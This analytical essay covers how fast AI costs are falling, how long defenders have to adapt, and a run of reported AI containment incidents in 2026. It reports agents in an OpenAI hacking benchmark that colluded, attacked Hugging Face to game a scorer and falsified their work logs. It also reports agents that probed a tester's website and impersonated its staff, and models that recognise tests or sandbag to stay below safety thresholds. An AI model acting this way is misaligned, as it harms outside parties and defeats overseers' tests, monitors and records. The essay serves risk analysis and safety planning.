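The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The drop is sometimes much steeper. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

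Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, perhaps because the first company to offer it can briefly charge extra. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices initially fall 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the decline slows evenly, a task that initially costs $1,000 will cost $77 after eight months, $27 after a year and $3 after two.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what people pay for real work.

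These rates affect how long the adaptation buffer lasts. Suppose criminals would pay up to $1,000 for AI to carry out a certain attack. The table shows how many months the price would take to fall to $1,000. The last column uses Roodman and Bye's changing rate and assumes the decline stays at 4.7-fold a year after the second year.

| Cost when the ability first appears | Price falls 5-fold a year | Price falls 13-fold a year | Fast at first, then slower |
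|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 17 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| $100,000 | 34 months | 22 months | 16 months |
| $1 million | 52 months | 32 months | 32 months |

If the cost of an attack falls 13-fold a year, each tenfold increase in the starting cost gives defenders about 11 more months. When an attack already costs $1,000 at the model's release, the price doesn't delay attackers. The company can still keep the model private or make it refuse dangerous requests, but this helps only until other developers catch up. Open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier, and their users can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

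Defenders benefit from lower prices too. If checking one program for flaws costs $1,000 today, checking 10,000 costs $10 million now but about $770,000 a year later. However, people still have to test and install each repair. A hospital that can update its equipment only a few times a year gains little from finding flaws faster, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the full cost of useful work will fall more slowly, because it includes failed attempts, checks and human approval. This may favour attackers, because a criminal can profit even if only a few of a thousand attacks succeed, while a power company can't risk installing flawed repairs.

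### Where defences held

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment test results, despite competing with other developers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so this is weaker evidence about what a company would do if it were losing customers.

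Ordinary computer security has held up well so far, at least where people practise it. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

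This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders should protect the points attackers target instead of trying to keep AI from attackers. But "nearly all" becomes less reassuring as attacks multiply. An organisation that stops 99% of attacks suffers one breach if it faces 100 and ten if it faces 1,000. To suffer only one breach from 1,000 attacks, it would have to stop 99.9%. The agency's judgment also covers only the attacks it knows about, and many organisations don't follow the practice it recommends.

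### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known containment failure began as a test of hacking skill. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a set of runs on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must use a particular flaw to break into software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Over the next five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

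Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags anyway. But they believed that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating. They looked for ways to fool the program, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never built this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

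The agents were therefore trying to get a better score. They did not set out to harm anyone, and stealing the answers was not their main aim. Some joined the attack after writing in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. They also organised themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the group.

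OpenAI's containment failed because the agents shared a software installation service that wasn't designed to stop its users from communicating. A company can close that route once it knows about it, but it has to find the next one before its agents do. Nobody stopped the agents in the nearly three days between the first message and the attack. The attack wound down after many of the runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once.

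METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's own report and did not have to rely on it.

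Cotra was one of the investigators. The subtitle of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". In September 2026, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

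In October, AI agents went outside the bounds of an alignment test run by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. According to Epoch AI, the agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They did not reach any private data.

### Noticing in time

A model does not have to be very capable to escape notice. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) also describes gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its agents.

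A fast shutdown system such as OpenAI's works only after somebody gives the order, and during the September escape staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. Companies therefore also need monitoring that covers everything their agents do, and staff who will stop a job before they are sure something is wrong.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Companies add safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. A model that recognises a test can avoid triggering these safeguards by behaving better than it would in ordinary use, or by deliberately doing badly at a dangerous task so that its score stays below the threshold.

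Suppose a model would break the rules in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and follows the rules in those. Testers would see it break the rules in 0.5% of tests, so it would pass if the company's limit were 1%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind wouldn't correct that figure, but would make the company more confident in it.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but if a model nearly always suspects a test, researchers have little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

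Improvement on safety tests is also harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was evaluating it, according to the company's safety report (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Such a model may do better on a safety test because it is safer or because it is better at recognising the test.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a program would score them and broke the rules because of it. They also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found that an agent had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Testers who rely on such records to find misbehaviour need to store them where the agents can't change them.

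Even an honest measurement may be too imprecise to trigger a safeguard. Anthropic crosses its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when its progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so they fall on both sides of the threshold. Anthropic said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

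In a separate review of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Companies could deal with this uncertainty by acting when a model might have crossed a threshold instead of waiting for proof. They would then sometimes delay a safe model, which they have reason to avoid.

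Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automated research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Threats that defenders can foresee

Defenders can prepare for cyberattacks and engineered diseases without knowing which model an attacker will use. Once a software flaw is patched, neither people nor AI can exploit it, and screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop customers from buying dangerous sequences, whatever they have learned from a model. Defenders can also measure these defences, for example by tracking how many days it takes to install a patch or what share of test orders a DNA company catches.

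It is less clear how much AI already helps people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is better evidence than a written exam because the novices had to do the work by hand. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

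The trial also can't show what later models can do. The best public model of mid-2025 scored about 147.5 on Epoch's scale. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the record had risen by almost nine points, and Fable 5.2 has since scored 174. The gain since mid-2025 is bigger than the gain from GPT-4 to the models of mid-2025, even allowing a few points for Epoch's change of method. The Institute for Progress cites research showing that current models can design working virus genomes and are much better than human virologists at answering troubleshooting questions about complex experiments. Advice of that kind could help a novice, but measuring how much would require another trial.

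Governments could run such trials regularly, but each would take months, and its results would apply to models that were no longer the best. They would do better to decide on biological defences before the evidence is complete, since factories for protective equipment take longer to build than a new model takes to train. Cyber defenders can wait a little longer, because they can use each new model themselves once they have access.

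### Loss of control

Preparing for a model that escapes human control is harder, because nobody knows what it would do. Developers can still take worthwhile precautions, such as training models without internet access, keeping agents' permissions narrow, protecting the weights and practising shutting systems down. These would also help against human attackers. But developers have no equivalent of a DNA screening test to show how well the precautions would work against a more capable system.

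Most of the evidence comes from incidents in which models pursued high scores, made obvious mistakes and left long records of their reasoning. Nobody knows how far the lessons apply to a model that hides its reasoning and has a reason to avoid shutdown. Researchers can measure how many people complete a laboratory task with an AI model's help, but they can't safely release a dangerous model to test whether the world's defences would stop it.

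More testing doesn't solve this problem. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million, they would need three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use so closely that the model couldn't tell the difference. Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents did things together that none could have done alone.
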